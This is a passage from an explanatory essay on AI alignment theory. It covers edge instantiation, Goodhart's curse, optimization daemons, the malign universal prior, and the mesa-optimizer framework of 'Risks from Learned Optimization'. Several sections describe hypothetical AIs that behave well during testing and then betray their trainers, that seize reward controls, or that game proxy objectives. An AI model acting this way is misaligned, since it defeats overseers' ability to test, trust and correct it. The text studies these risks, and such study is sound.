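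This is a good argument against short formulas like "maximise compression", but designers could instead have the AI learn a long and complicated goal from examples. Arbital counts the danger of unforeseen maxima as a reason to try this, but doesn't regard learning the goal as a full solution, because a complicated learned goal may also have its maximum somewhere that nobody foresaw. That is possible, but the comparison with *Hamlet* doesn't show that it is likely for a learned goal. The likelihood would depend on how closely the learned goal matched V in unfamiliar cases.

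In support of the third premise, Yudkowsky's *Cognitive uncontainability* (2015) compares us to a novice playing chess against a strong program. The novice can't imagine everything the program might do on the board, and so can't check its options one by one, but knows that it won't do anything away from the board. The comparison therefore suggests reducing the danger by giving an AI a narrow job and few ways to affect anything else.

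Another part of the premise is that the AI will search strongly, and some critics think designers should avoid building it that way. An AI that examines every possible plan to find the one that scores highest is in effect also searching for mistakes in its scoring rule. People don't usually plan like this. Someone who wants to cheer up a friend thinks of a few things the friend might enjoy and picks one. Arbital lists several proposals for AIs that search less exhaustively, such as having the AI imitate what a particular person would do, stay within kinds of plans that people have already approved, or stop well short of the maximum. None is guaranteed to work, and a plan that scores only adequately on U could still be bad by V. But they show that the third premise is partly a prediction about which systems people will choose to build.

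The argument depends mostly on the fourth premise. Without it, edge instantiation would be an ordinary engineering fault, like the one in the boat race, which OpenAI's researchers could have fixed by changing the score. Yudkowsky had seen people propose goals with this flaw, hear about the disaster that would follow, and reply that of course they would have excluded that disaster. He expected the next maximum after that exclusion to be just as bad.

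His evidence is a series of imagined patches, each of which fails for an understandable reason. They show that the first patch a designer thinks of may not work, but not that later ones will fail too. He called the claim a hypothesis and did not say the problem was unsolvable. He thought designers would need a goal that covers everything people care about, a way to limit how hard a system optimizes, a way to make it avoid large effects on the world, or some other way to avoid the problem. MIRI had no solution to offer at the time.

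Yudkowsky argued, as he had to Hibbard, that testing may miss the bad maxima because a weak AI may not have access to them yet. Arbital calls it a "context disaster" when an AI behaves well with the options it has during development and badly with the options it gains later. Testing would still catch the flaws that a weak system can exploit, but it would be much less reassuring about a system that was about to gain abilities unlike any it had during the tests.

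### Wouldn't it know what we meant?

Richard Loosemore, an AI researcher, thought that all these stories depended on an implausible machine. In a 2014 paper he discussed a story he called the Maverick Nanny, in which programmers tell a machine to make people happy and it decides to put everyone on a dopamine drip, whether they like it or not. Loosemore argued that a machine clever enough to force this on humanity must be very good at using context, and would therefore notice that people begging it to stop are not what anyone means by happy.

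Loosemore expected an intelligent machine to judge its plans the way a person makes sense of a room. Thousands of small clues, which he called weak constraints, jointly settle what the person sees, so one misleading clue makes little difference. An absurd plan would conflict with a huge number of things the machine knew about people, and the machine could accept it only if all of those constraints failed independently at the same time.

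The usual reply to the objection that a machine would know what we meant is that it would still pursue the goal it was given. Bostrom wrote that the machine may well understand that its programmers did not want electrodes in their brains, but that its goal is to make them happy, not to do what they meant. Similarly, people who understand that sex evolved for reproduction still use birth control.

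This is a good reply if the machine's goal is separate from its understanding of the world, because the machine can then learn about human wishes without its goal changing. But it doesn't address the machine Loosemore was describing, which uses the same knowledge to understand people and to choose its plans. The two sides were partly disagreeing about which design is realistic. Loosemore doubted that a machine with a rigid, separate goal could ever become superintelligent. His critics saw no difficulty, since ordinary software already pursues its targets very effectively without any wisdom about them.

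Loosemore's design also has a weakness, because his argument depends on the constraints failing independently. If each of twenty constraints had an independent one in ten chance of failing, a plan would get past all of them once in 10²⁰ tries. But if the machine learned all twenty from the same flawed source, they might all fail together. This happened with the tank photographs, where the weather was misleading in every picture.

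Critics also pointed out that people disagree about what is good. Some intelligent people believe that humanity should voluntarily die out, and a machine that weighed human opinions could conceivably reach the same conclusion. Loosemore answered that it would have to disregard an enormous number of opposing considerations to do so. His answer seems fair for extreme conclusions like this one, but it doesn't help with questions on which people are more evenly divided.

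Loosemore's objection seriously weakens the idea that a superintelligence would misread a simple request. People who take edge instantiation seriously can accept this, because they worry about what the machine is trying to achieve. But they then need to explain why designers who can build a machine that understands them so well could not get it to act on that understanding.

### Goodhart's curse

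The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to break down when governments try to use them for control. This became known as Goodhart's law. Yudkowsky combined it with the optimizer's curse, an idea from decision analysis. If you choose the option with the highest estimated value from among many, you will tend to choose one that you have overestimated. He called the combination "Goodhart's curse". When an AI optimizes a proxy U in place of V, its search for high values of U is also a search for places where U is too high compared with V.

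Suppose that V follows a bell curve across the options, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Let U be V plus an independent error with the same distribution. If an option has a U of 4, our best guess is that its V is 2 and its error is 2. Among 1,000 options, the one with the highest U will have, on average, a U of about 4.6 and a V of about 2.3. The option with the highest V will have a V of about 3.2 on average.

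If the AI searches through a million options instead, the winner's V rises to about 3.4. The proxy overstates V by more than before, but the result is still better. Optimizing a flawed proxy harder can therefore be worthwhile if its errors are of this mild kind.

Searching more widely is a bad idea if the errors are occasionally enormous compared with any real difference in value. The search will mostly turn up enormous errors, and the winner may be no better by V than an option chosen at random. The smiling faces example is worse still, because the plans that produce the most faces also destroy what the designers valued. So the mathematics of Goodhart's curse does not by itself predict catastrophe. The outcome depends on the errors far from the ordinary cases, which the designers know least about.

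*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, a 2018 paper by David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant, distinguishes four ways a proxy can fail. Garrabrant had earlier illustrated them in a blog post with examples about basketball, where height and skill are correlated.

| Variant | How the proxy fails | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Regressional | Choosing the highest score also selects for error in the score | The tallest person in a group is probably not its best player |
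| Extremal | A relationship that holds in ordinary cases breaks down in extreme ones | Robert Wadlow, the tallest man on record at 2.72 metres, needed leg braces to walk |
| Causal | The proxy goes along with the goal but does not cause it | A short person takes up basketball in order to grow taller |
| Adversarial | Others with different goals exploit the choice of proxy | Players lie about their height to a team that wants tall players |

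The bell-curve calculation illustrates the regressional variant. Edge instantiation is mainly extremal, because smiles are a reasonable guide to happiness in the ordinary world but not in a world full of molecule-sized smiley faces.

The adversarial variant fits less neatly under problems with proxies. It involves another agent that produces the score to achieve its own goal. In the basketball example that agent is a player, but it could also be an AI system in training that behaves well because good behaviour will get it released. The score may describe exactly the behaviour the trainers want. It is a proxy only in the sense that they rely on good behaviour in training as evidence of how the system will behave afterwards.

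### Whose goal is U?

Every machine in these stories pursues the goal its designers gave it. The smile machine aims for as many smiles as possible, and the AI with the cauldron aims to have it full. This assumption is safe if programmers write U directly into a planning program, because the program then ranks its plans by U. The examples all work best as stories about programs of this kind.

In an early version of the page on unforeseen maxima, the designer proposed to give the AI a "criterion" U. LessWrong's revision history shows that an editor later changed "criterion" to "goal". The two words are interchangeable for a planning program with U written into it. But if designers use U to train a neural network, U is only the criterion for selecting the network, and the network's goal may differ from it.

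Arbital's comparison of unforeseen maxima with context disasters came close to this point. According to that comparison, a context disaster could involve a standard the AI had learned in training as well as a utility function a programmer had thought up. But it did not address whether the learned standard would match the one the trainers used for scoring. If a network trained on U ends up pursuing something else, its designers have to worry about the unforeseen maxima of that other goal, which they never wrote down and may not know about.

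## Optimization daemons

In chapter 10 of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom discussed "tool AI", software that has no goals of its own and only answers requests, as a route planner does. Some people hoped that such software would avoid the danger of badly chosen goals. Bostrom thought that a sufficiently powerful tool would have to search for solutions that met the user's criterion, and that either the solution or the search process could cause trouble. The solution might be a "perverse instantiation", which meets the criterion in a way the user didn't intend. The search process could be dangerous because clever software might plan its own search, and a good plan could begin with seizing more computers and getting rid of anyone who might interrupt.

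In the second case, the user may have described the right solution perfectly, and the harm happens while the software searches for it. But the software is still looking for what the user asked for, and no part of it has acquired a different goal.

### An optimizer inside an optimizer

Arbital's *Optimization daemons* took that further step. LessWrong's *Mesa-Optimization* attributes the page to Yudkowsky, and LessWrong Wiki's *Optimization daemons* gives its date as probably 2016. Yudkowsky claimed that heavily optimizing a system can turn it into an optimizer. He called the new optimizer a "daemon" of the old one, especially if it was more powerful or had different goals.

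His main example was again human evolution. Natural selection optimized DNA so heavily that, in one case, the DNA came to specify a brain that could make plans. At first, pursuing the brain's goals led to leaving descendants. Then humans began to invent and share ideas. Their abilities grew so quickly that their circumstances changed, and pursuing their goals no longer reliably led them to copy their DNA.

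Wei Dai had made a similar comparison in 2003. In Yudkowsky's version, the daemon's own growth in ability changes its circumstances, and that change separates its goals from those of the process that made it. Designers would therefore not be safe even if they kept the outside world perfectly stable.

Yudkowsky rejected the hope that daemons tend to improve on their makers, on the basis of the orthogonality thesis. If the thesis is true, the fact that humans are kinder than natural selection gives little reason to expect the same of other daemons.

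He also imagined a general AI that heavily optimizes one of its internal parts, until a daemon emerges from that part and takes over. The daemon's goal is to maximise something that used to correlate with the amount of available memory. Here the daemon arises inside an AI that is already running, whereas in the maze example it is the network that people set out to train. The same reasoning applies to both cases, but the available precautions differ.

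### Four conditions

Yudkowsky wanted at least one of these conditions to hold wherever an AI system applies optimization pressure to anything:

1. The pressure is too weak to create daemons, and people can reliably know this.
2. The space of possible solutions cannot contain a daemon, however hard the search.
3. The AI understands optimization and daemons well enough to avoid creating separate mechanisms that reason.
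4. Any reasoning subsystem the AI creates shares all of its goals and safety properties.

He thought every system at the time seemed to meet the first condition, except for the requirement of knowing that it did. For the second, he gave the example of a neural network with three layers, no loops and fewer than a trillion neurons, which he thought would probably never produce a daemon. But a space too limited to contain a planner may also lack solutions to problems that require planning.

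The third condition is vulnerable to the nearest unblocked strategy problem, which defeated the patches in the cauldron example. If the AI follows a rule against one type of daemon, it may create a similar type that the rule doesn't cover. Under the fourth condition, if the original AI has a limited task and a shutdown button, every subsystem it builds must have the same limits, and the same button must stop them all.

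An advanced AI that improves its own parts might understand them well enough to meet the last two conditions. Gradient descent works without such understanding, so people who train networks must either rely on the first two conditions or examine the networks and supply the understanding themselves.

### What the argument needs

The argument for expecting daemons assumes strong optimization pressure, because a brief search through a few candidates would be unlikely to find anything as elaborate as a planner.

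It also needs a space of solutions rich enough to contain optimizers, and some reason for the search to settle on one. For example, a grid of 10 by 10 squares, each open or blocked, has 2^100 possible maze layouts, or about 10³⁰, so no network could memorise a route for each. A procedure that searches for a route takes only a few lines of code and works on all of them, so a network with limited capacity might do best by searching. But it might also do well with a rule of thumb, such as keeping one hand on the wall, which solves many mazes without searching. The need for a general solution therefore makes an optimizer more likely but doesn't guarantee one.

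The third premise is that selection depends on performance alone, as it did in the maze example. Finally, circumstances must change so that the actions that best serve the daemon's goal differ from those that best meet the selection criterion. Otherwise, the daemon would go on doing what its designers wanted.

The third premise separates this argument from edge instantiation. The smile machine also searches hard, and its behaviour also changes when it gains new options. But it ranks plans by a goal its designers gave it, whereas a process that produces a daemon ranks whole systems by their behaviour, which does not determine the selected system's goal.

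### Reasoners inside a predictor

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who later worked at OpenAI, described an extreme case in 2016. He asked what would happen if someone made predictions with the universal prior, an idealized method that considers every possible computer program. As Mark Xu explains in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, the method gives more weight to shorter programs. In the usual version, a program of ℓ bits gets a weight proportional to 2^−ℓ, so each extra bit halves the weight. To predict the next bit of some data, the method discards every program whose output doesn't match the data so far and takes a weighted vote of the rest.

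The method doesn't penalize programs for running a long time, so a short program can simulate a whole universe with simple laws for as long as it takes intelligent life to evolve there. Christiano argued that the inhabitants might try to influence anyone using the universal prior. They could look for places in other universes where somebody was using it to make important decisions, and arrange for their own universe to output predictions of the data at one of those places. They would predict correctly for a while, because a single wrong bit would eliminate their program. When a decision that mattered to them came up, they could give whatever prediction served their purposes.

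This only works if their program has a lot of weight. It competes with a program that simulates our universe and specifies where in it the data comes from, such as a particular camera. Specifying one camera in a whole universe takes many bits. The inhabitants may need fewer, because they consider only places where somebody is relying on the universal prior, and they favour the important ones. Suppose the program that simulates our universe is 1,000 bits long and theirs is 990. Their program then has 2^10, or about 1,000, times the weight, and it almost completely controls the prediction.

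Under the perfect-criterion test, this failure is a problem with search, because the user wanted accurate predictions and the method eliminated every program that had made a mistake. Even if giving more weight to short programs was a bad choice, it wasn't a bad choice of goal, because that rule doesn't define a good prediction. It breaks ties between programs that have predicted equally well, as inductive bias did among the concepts that fitted the tank photographs.

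*Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* raises a serious difficulty. The inhabitants could influence the universal prior, but they could not predict how anyone would use it, because no computer can calculate it and so they could never simulate its users. They could simulate people who used a practical substitute, but they would have almost no influence on that substitute, because it would favour fast programs, and a program that has to simulate galaxies before it makes a prediction is extremely slow.

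One reply was that manipulation rarely requires a complete simulation. An expert who is one of ten advising a government can guess which signals the government will trust without building a copy of it. The critic answered that an idealization can leave out what matters. The layer of slow air around an aeroplane wing takes up almost no space, but a model that omits it will get the wing's behaviour badly wrong. The critic's point seems right about practical prediction methods, where speed matters a great deal, but it leaves open whether any method in use is slow and general enough to have the problem.

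Another doubt was whether the inhabitants would be attacking anyone. If the ideal method concludes that simulators may be about to interfere with its data, it may simply be right. In *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, a sceptic who had held this view reported changing it "somewhat".

### Rockets and whales

In *Are daemons a problem for ideal agents?* (2017), Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at MIRI, examined whether an ideal predictor with unlimited computing time could still be misled by its own hypotheses. She described the piece as mostly a restatement of points Christiano had made.

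In Taylor's example, an agent wants to send a rocket to Neptune. It can think about rockets, or it can simulate an alien civilization and ask the aliens for a design. The aliens may have good reason to supply a rocket that works, but they might also fill it with robots that serve their own values. Taylor found it odd that the agent could do better by thinking about aliens thinking about rockets than by thinking about rockets directly.

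She made the puzzle precise with a toy model. A rocket design is a string of ones and zeros whose first digit shows whether the rocket is treacherous. The rocket works only if a hash function, which scrambles strings in an unpredictable way, turns the design into a string that starts with 100 zeros. Finding a working design by trial and error would take about 2^100 attempts, but checking one is easy. The aliens know two working designs, one safe and one treacherous. The agent knows neither, and would prefer a treacherous rocket to a useless one. So the aliens send the treacherous design, and the agent checks that it works and uses it.

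The agent loses out only because the aliens know something it doesn't. But the aliens are a computation that the agent is running. If the agent could use every fact computed inside it, it would know both designs and could choose the safe one. Taylor concluded that an ideal agent might not have a problem with daemons. One commenter suspected that extracting the knowledge was possible but would make the agent slower.

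Twelve days later, in *Maximally efficient agents will probably have an anti-daemon immune system*, Taylor qualified her conclusion. She now thought that an agent making the best use of limited resources would probably have some daemons and spend part of its resources controlling them. Such an agent divides its goal into subgoals and gives them to subagents, which divide them further. The goal can become corrupted at every level.

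She compared this to cancer in whales. A cancer can take over a whale, but it can't gather food, and it would need defences against further cancers. Any animal that lives as whales do has to devote resources to such defences, so cancer doesn't put whales at a particular disadvantage against their competitors. Similarly, an AI taken over by daemons would need its own protection from daemons. If every efficient agent has to devote resources to this protection, an agent with good goals can do so and still compete.

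An agent that wanted to be safer than its competitors could still need a lot more resources. Suppose there are ten levels of subagents, and better security at each level adds 10 percent to the resources needed for everything below it. The total rises by a factor of 1.1^10, or about 2.6. Taylor wasn't sure that real AI systems would have this structure.

A commenter on the second post doubted that well-built minds develop sophisticated daemons at all, since the parts of the human brain that process vision are heavily optimized but never seem to try to take over. This is a fair objection to treating every complicated subsystem as a possible rival, but it is less reassuring about subsystems that, unlike vision, have to make long-term plans.

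### From daemons to worst cases

Taylor's agents were abstract, but Christiano wanted to know whether people could safely train neural networks with methods much like existing ones. In February 2018 he wrote that this might be impossible if the difficulty of improving a model's worst-case performance were combined with "an unlucky empirical situation". According to LessWrong Wiki, the last three words of that phrase linked to Arbital's page on daemons.

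Ordinary training improves average performance, which can be excellent even if a model occasionally does something disastrous. If it does so on one input in a million, trainers who test it on a million random inputs have about a 37 percent chance of seeing no disaster (0.999999^1,000,000 ≈ 0.37). With an ordinary fault, users would rarely see one either. But a daemon might recognise when testing was over and cause a disaster when it had most to gain. Trainers could then infer little about the failure rate in use from the rate in testing.

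Christiano concentrated on failures in which a model uses its intelligence to do something actively bad, and discussed three ways to prevent them. In adversarial training, a second system looks for inputs that make the model fail, and the trainers add those inputs to its training. Verification aims to prove that no input produces a certain kind of failure. Transparency means looking inside the model to see what it is computing.

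Each of these approaches has an obvious weakness. An adversary may miss failures that later occur in the real world. A proof needs an exact statement of what counts as a disaster, and human values are hard to state exactly. People who inspect a model may not understand what they see.

Christiano's main reason for hope was that training can make part of a network intelligent only if that part does something during training. A daemon that betrayed its trainers would have to use reasoning that had already run in training and reached a different conclusion there. He imagined aliens who breed humans to solve mathematical problems. The aliens might conclude from the humans' behaviour that the humans would always cooperate, but they might discover by looking inside the humans' heads that the humans cooperated only because they expected to die otherwise.

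The change of focus let researchers work on the problem without first settling what a daemon is. In a 2018 post offering a prize for objections to his approach, Christiano provisionally granted that daemons would be catastrophic "if you couldn't train robust models". He therefore needed models that never behaved catastrophically, whatever happened inside them. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* later adopted his standard, under which a model is good enough if it always behaves acceptably and scores well on average.

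In *Open question: are minimal circuits daemon-free?* (2018), Christiano wrote that he was "pretty convinced" daemons were a real problem for the universal prior, and he suspected they also affected some realistic learning procedures. He attributed the problem in the universal prior to "too much compute" and asked whether selecting only for low compute use would eliminate daemons.

His version of the question concerned Boolean circuits, which are networks of simple logical operations. A short program can run for billions of years by repeating its instructions, but a circuit needs separate components for every step, so the smallest circuit that solves a problem cannot include unnecessary steps. A daemon that predicts well as a means to something else has to work out that predicting well will help it. A circuit that predicted well without this reasoning ought to be smaller.

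Christiano could not turn this into a proof, because the useful part of a daemon's computation might be so scrambled together with the rest that no efficient method could separate them. A proof would not have made ordinary training safe either, since almost all realistic learning procedures strongly favour simplicity, and the simplest solution may not be the one that uses the least computation. He valued the question mainly as practice for harder ones.

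### Delegation and subsystems

By late 2018, MIRI researchers had put the two worries under different headings. Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant were writing a series of posts about embedded agents, which are part of the world they act on, unlike a person playing a video game, who can affect the game only through the controller. An embedded agent has to reason about a larger world that contains it, and it is made of parts that can go wrong. Demski and Garrabrant divided the difficulties into four groups, two of which were "robust delegation" and "subsystem alignment".

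In robust delegation, an agent creates a more intelligent successor and wants it to pursue the agent's goals. Humans building an advanced AI are in this position. Robust delegation includes the problems described by Goodhart's law. In *Embedded Agency*, the revised version of the series, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) remark that these problems would not arise if the system directly optimized what people wanted instead of a proxy.

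Subsystem alignment concerns conflict among an agent's parts, which can arise when the agent divides up its work. A house-building agent might create a subagent whose only goal is good stairs, and the subagent might pursue that goal at the expense of the house. Designers could try to prevent this in a subagent they had planned, but a search may produce an optimizer that nobody planned. Demski and Garrabrant write that this gives you "two chances for misalignment, where you previously had one". The new optimizer may pursue something different "even if we get value specification exactly right", because the situations it meets later will differ from those in training.

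This is very close to Carlsmith's distinction, and the two remarks apply something like the perfect-criterion test, but the boundaries differ. Demski and Garrabrant use robust delegation to cover an AI that behaves well in training so that it can later seize the button that controls its rewards. They place an optimizer that arises in a search, and behaves well so that the search will keep it, under subsystem alignment. They also connect the second case to adversarial Goodhart and warn readers not to treat their groups as completely separate.

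They illustrate the limits of testing with a program that should print only ones, where printing a zero would be a catastrophe. Its users can run it but can't understand its code. Many programs print ones for a long time before printing a zero. Let BB(*L*) be the most steps that any program of length *L* runs before printing its first zero, leaving out programs that never print a zero. To be certain that a program of length *L* was safe, its users would have to watch it for BB(*L*) steps. BB is a form of the Busy Beaver function, which eventually grows faster than any function a computer can calculate.

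Averaging over programs doesn't help. Even if every program but the worst printed its zero at once, the average wait would be BB(*L*) divided by the number of programs. That number grows only exponentially with *L*, so the average would still eventually outgrow every computable function. This strong result is about arbitrary programs that nobody can read. It doesn't show that trained networks are anywhere near this bad, and it gives researchers a good reason to try to read them.

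Nostalgebraist, a pseudonymous reader of Demski and Garrabrant's *Subsystem Alignment* (2018), asked whether the heading covered every Goodhart problem in a subsystem or only those that arise when the subsystem is intelligent. He worried about mismatches between scores and goals in his own machine learning work, but could usually limit the damage. One of his models only chose which items to show a user, and he thought even a superhuman intelligence could do little harm that way.

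David Manheim replied that the basic difficulty doesn't depend on the subsystem's intelligence, because any subsystem will have an incomplete goal if designers can't give it the full one. He was describing a problem with proxies inside the machine, while the daemon argument concerns a subsystem with a goal that nobody gave it, and "subsystem alignment" covered both problems.

### What evolution can support

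Demski and Garrabrant also relied on evolution to show that daemons were more than a theoretical possibility. In the version of their article on MIRI's site, they acknowledge that evolution can be described as optimizing many different things, or as not optimizing at all. They thought this didn't matter, because an agent that did want to maximize reproduction might use a process resembling evolution. This is enough for the thought experiment, but it means that we are attributing the criterion to natural selection, which never had it as a target.

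*The Selfish Machine*, by the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich, criticises a different evolutionary argument about AI. Dan Hendrycks had argued that competition between companies and between armies would favour AI systems that deceive people and gain power. Boudry and Friederich replied that AI development is more like the domestication of animals than like evolution in the wild, because people decide which systems to keep and can select for obedience and harmlessness. They agreed that AI systems reproducing without human supervision could be very dangerous.

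Their reply weakens the case for expecting AI systems to become selfish in the way wild animals are. It has less force against the daemon argument, which doesn't depend on competition or selfishness. A dog breeder who selects for gentleness can see how a dog behaves but not why. This seldom matters with dogs, because a dog can't pretend to be gentle for several years to achieve some other goal, but a more capable system might be able to.

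Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, challenged the comparison more directly in 2023. Natural selection acts on genes, and genes do not contain an adult's values. They build a brain with a reward system, which then learns from experience. Pope therefore thought that training a network was more like a person's lifetime of learning than like evolution, which was closer to a programmer adjusting the training set-up. On this view, people who love ice cream have not departed from their training, because they learned to like it when eating it was rewarding. Each of them also learned from scratch in the modern world, rather than being trained in the Stone Age and then released into a world with ice cream shops.

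Natural selection can influence a person's values only indirectly, whereas gradient descent adjusts the network itself at every step. This is a strong objection to using birth control or ice cream to forecast what a trained network will do. But learning within a lifetime doesn't reliably produce people who pursue reward for its own sake either. Many people refuse a drug they know would be intensely rewarding because they care about their work or their children. They learned to care about those things partly through rewards, and they now act on that care even when a different choice would bring more reward.

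The comparison with lifetime learning therefore still supports the claim that a learner's goals can differ from the signal that trained it. It gives less reason to expect the difference to be catastrophic, since people's values usually stay fairly close to what has rewarded them. The evolutionary example also doesn't show how often daemons arise. In Yudkowsky's account, natural selection pushed hard enough to create one "in one case", among the millions of species it has produced.

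## The 2019 framework of learned optimizers

*Risks from Learned Optimization* (evhub 2019) introduced separate terms for the search problem. Evan Hubinger, Chris van Merwijk, Vladimir Mikulik and Joar Skalse contributed equally to the work, and Scott Garrabrant was the fifth author. MIRI, where Hubinger had been an intern, supported the research. Ecosyste.ms, an index of software projects, dates the repository containing the paper's source text to 12 February 2019. The five-part Alignment Forum version is dated 31 May and appears under Hubinger's username. The paper followed in June.

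Hubinger and colleagues thanked Christiano and Demski for comments and took up Christiano's questions about the universal prior and minimal circuits. But they thought the word "daemon" was potentially misleading and hoped to replace it. The word had come out of discussions about humans and evolution, and they thought it carried "anthropomorphic connotations". It suggests a creature living inside the machine, but in their framework the learned optimizer is the neural network itself, if training has produced a network that runs a search. They also assumed that a simple procedure like gradient descent had produced the learned optimizer, whereas earlier writers had often imagined an intelligent agent creating subagents.

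### Two optimizers and their objectives

An optimizer, in this framework, searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective it explicitly represents. Gradient descent counts as one, because it looks for settings of a network that score well. The authors call the learning process the base optimizer. If the network it produces also runs a search, that network is a mesa-optimizer. ("Mesa" is meant as the opposite of "meta". A meta-optimizer works one level above the base optimizer, for example by tuning it, and a mesa-optimizer works one level below.)

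The base objective is the criterion that training uses to select a network, such as total reward in a game. The mesa-objective is whatever the network uses to rank its own options. Programmers choose the base objective but don't write the mesa-objective, which is just one that led to good scores in training.

The framework also includes a behavioural objective, the objective a system appears to pursue. More exactly, it is what perfect inverse reinforcement learning would recover by working backwards from the system's behaviour to a reward that explains it. A system can have a behavioural objective without a mesa-objective. On the podcast AXRP in 2021, Hubinger gave the example of OpenAI Five, a group of programs that played the video game Dota 2 at a roughly professional level. The programs clearly behaved as if they were trying to win, but he guessed that they relied on many rules of thumb,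 with little search and no coherent internal objective.

Two equations connect the base objective to the mesa-objective:

- θ* = argmax_θ E[O_base(π_θ)]
- π_θ = argmax_π E[O_mesa(π | θ)]

Here θ is the set of adjustable numbers in the network, and π_θ is the policy, or way of behaving, that they produce. In the second equation, a network with settings θ adopts the policy that scores best on its own objective. In the first, training picks the settings whose policy scores best on the base objective. The mesa-objective affects the training score only through the policy, which is why the two programs in the maze with the green arrow couldn't be told apart by their scores. The equations assume, as an idealization, that the network always finds its best policy.

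### Outer and inner alignment

Hubinger and colleagues defined outer alignment as closing the gap between what the programmers want and the base objective, and inner alignment as closing the gap between the base objective and the mesa-objective. The names refer to where each gap is, with the outer gap between the machine learning system and the people outside it, and the inner gap within the system.

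Their example was close to the maze with the green arrow. Every door in the training mazes happens to be red, so a program that earns its reward by reaching doors may learn to pursue either doors or red things. The trainers could also make the mistake themselves, by rewarding the program for reaching red things when they wanted it to reach doors. Combining the two possibilities gives four cases:

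| Designers want | Training rewards | Program pursues | Outer gap? | Inner gap? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Doors | Doors | Doors | No | No |
| Doors | Doors | Red things | No | Yes |
| Doors | Red things | Red things | Yes | No |
| Doors | Red things | Doors | Yes | Yes |

All four are possible, so the two problems are logically independent. In the last row, the program does what its designers wanted because the two errors cancel out. Nobody could rely on this, since the program might just as well have learned to pursue door handles, but it shows that a gap doesn't always lead to a bad outcome.

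Inner misalignment is a problem with search by the perfect-criterion test, since it can happen even when the outer gap is closed. But the new term covers less than Carlsmith's, because only a mesa-optimizer has a mesa-objective. A network that learned to reach red things by habit, without searching, would fail in the same mazes but not have an inner alignment problem in the strict sense.

The two problems are independent, but one measure might help with both. "Risks from Learned Optimization" lists unintended optimization as a separate danger, because a network that searches may take extreme actions nobody planned for. If trainers could prevent networks from becoming optimizers, the inner gap would not arise. A flawed base objective might also do less harm, since the network wouldn't push it to the extremes that Yudkowsky described under edge instantiation.

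### When would training produce a search?

Some tasks don't require search. A few simple rules are enough to play perfect tic-tac-toe, so training doesn't need to produce a player that looks ahead. Looking ahead does help in Go, chess and shogi, and "Risks from Learned Optimization" suggested that a network trained to play chess well without a hand-written search would plausibly have to learn something like that search.

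They explained the difference with a formula. Suppose a task has *N* different instances, each of which needs completely different behaviour. Training has a total of *P* bits of optimization power, where one bit is enough to cut the remaining options in half. It can spend them on tuning the network's behaviour directly, in which case it has to divide them among the *N* instances. Or it can spend some of them on building a search that applies *x* bits to whichever instance comes up. If such a search costs *f*(*x*) bits to build, the total applied to each instance is

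(P − f(x))/N + x

and the model assumes that training picks the *x* that makes this largest.

The formula doesn't specify *f*, so suppose *P* is 10,000 and a search of strength *x* costs *x*² bits. The best choices of *x* are then as follows:

| Instances (*N*) | Best search strength (*x*) | Cost of building the search | Tuning per instance | Total per instance | Total without any search |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
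| 10 | 5 | 25 | 997.5 | 1,002.5 | 1,000 |
| 100 | 50 | 2,500 | 75 | 125 | 100 |
| 200 | 100 | 10,000 | 0 | 100 | 50 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 10,000 | 0 | 100 | 10 |

With 10 instances, a search adds almost nothing, but with 1,000, a network that only searches gets ten times as much optimization per instance as one with only tuned habits. "Risks from Learned Optimization" therefore argues that varied environments should favour mesa-optimizers. It compares plants, which follow fairly simple rules that evolution has tuned directly, with animals, whose nervous systems can work out what to do in a particular situation.

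"Risks from Learned Optimization" calls this a toy model with "many questionable simplifying assumptions". The most doubtful assumption is probably that the instances of a task have nothing in common. If keeping one hand on the wall solves all of a thousand mazes, training has to tune that habit only once, and searching loses most of its advantage. The instances of real tasks fall somewhere between having nothing in common and all sharing one solution.

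The model also leaves out how training reaches the best value of *x*. Gradient descent improves a network in small steps, and half a search algorithm may be useless. If, in the case with 100 instances, the search did nothing until 2,000 of its 2,500 bits were in place, a process that needed an improvement at every step would never get there, even though the finished search would have been worth the 2,500 bits. "Risks from Learned Optimization" called this a question of reachability and suggested that the answer would depend on how well training could cross such gaps.

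The next argument in "Risks from Learned Optimization" was about compression. The route through a maze with 5,000 left-or-right junctions takes 5,000 bits to write down, but a program that can solve any maze may be shorter. If training favours short descriptions, it could therefore produce a general maze-solver even if the network only ever saw one maze.

"Risks from Learned Optimization" suggested that penalizing long running times might make mesa-optimizers less likely, because a search takes up little space but needs time to run, while looking up a stored answer is quick but takes up a lot of space. The same idea is behind Christiano's question about minimal circuits, and the paper conjectured that neither the smallest nor the shallowest circuit that solves a problem could be a mesa-optimizer.

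*Risks from Learned Optimization* also suggests that mesa-optimizers are more likely in larger networks, in networks with memory for storing intermediate results, and on tasks that involve predicting people. People plan, so a network that predicts them may need machinery for planning, which it could then use for its own purposes. Giving the network a hand-written search or keeping its tasks narrow might reduce the need for it to learn a search.

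"Risks from Learned Optimization" was a theoretical paper. Hubinger and his co-authors chose not to include experiments because they thought mesa-optimization would occur mainly in systems more advanced than those of 2019, and would be hard to recognise in networks that nobody could interpret. Two years later, Daniel Filan, the host of the podcast AXRP, asked Hubinger how many trained networks were mesa-optimizers. Hubinger said he had no idea, but guessed that most were not.

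### Cleaning for the wrong reason

"Risks from Learned Optimization" calls a mesa-optimizer robustly aligned if it pursues the base objective in new situations as well as familiar ones. A mesa-optimizer is pseudo-aligned if it only appears to do this, because its own objective agrees with the base objective on the training data. Hubinger and colleagues describe three kinds of pseudo-alignment, two of them with examples about a cleaning robot.

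In proxy alignment, the robot pursues something that correlated with cleaning during training. One robot might try to sweep dusty floors as often as possible. This cleans the floors, but if the robot gets the chance, it will scatter the dust so that it can sweep again. Another might try to collect as much dust as it can in its vacuum cleaner. In training, the easiest way to do this is to vacuum the floor, but later it may find that it can get more by vacuuming the soil in a potted plant.

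The sweeping robot produces clean floors as a side effect of pursuing its own objective, while the dust collector cleans the floor as a means to its own objective. More generally, some third thing *X* could increase both the robot's objective and the training objective during training. A robot that pursued *X* to further its own objective would then score well until *X* stopped increasing one of them.

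In approximate alignment, a network may be unable to represent the base objective exactly, so it pursues the closest version it can represent. The paper gives no cleaning example for this case, but one might be a robot whose model of dirt is slightly too simple.

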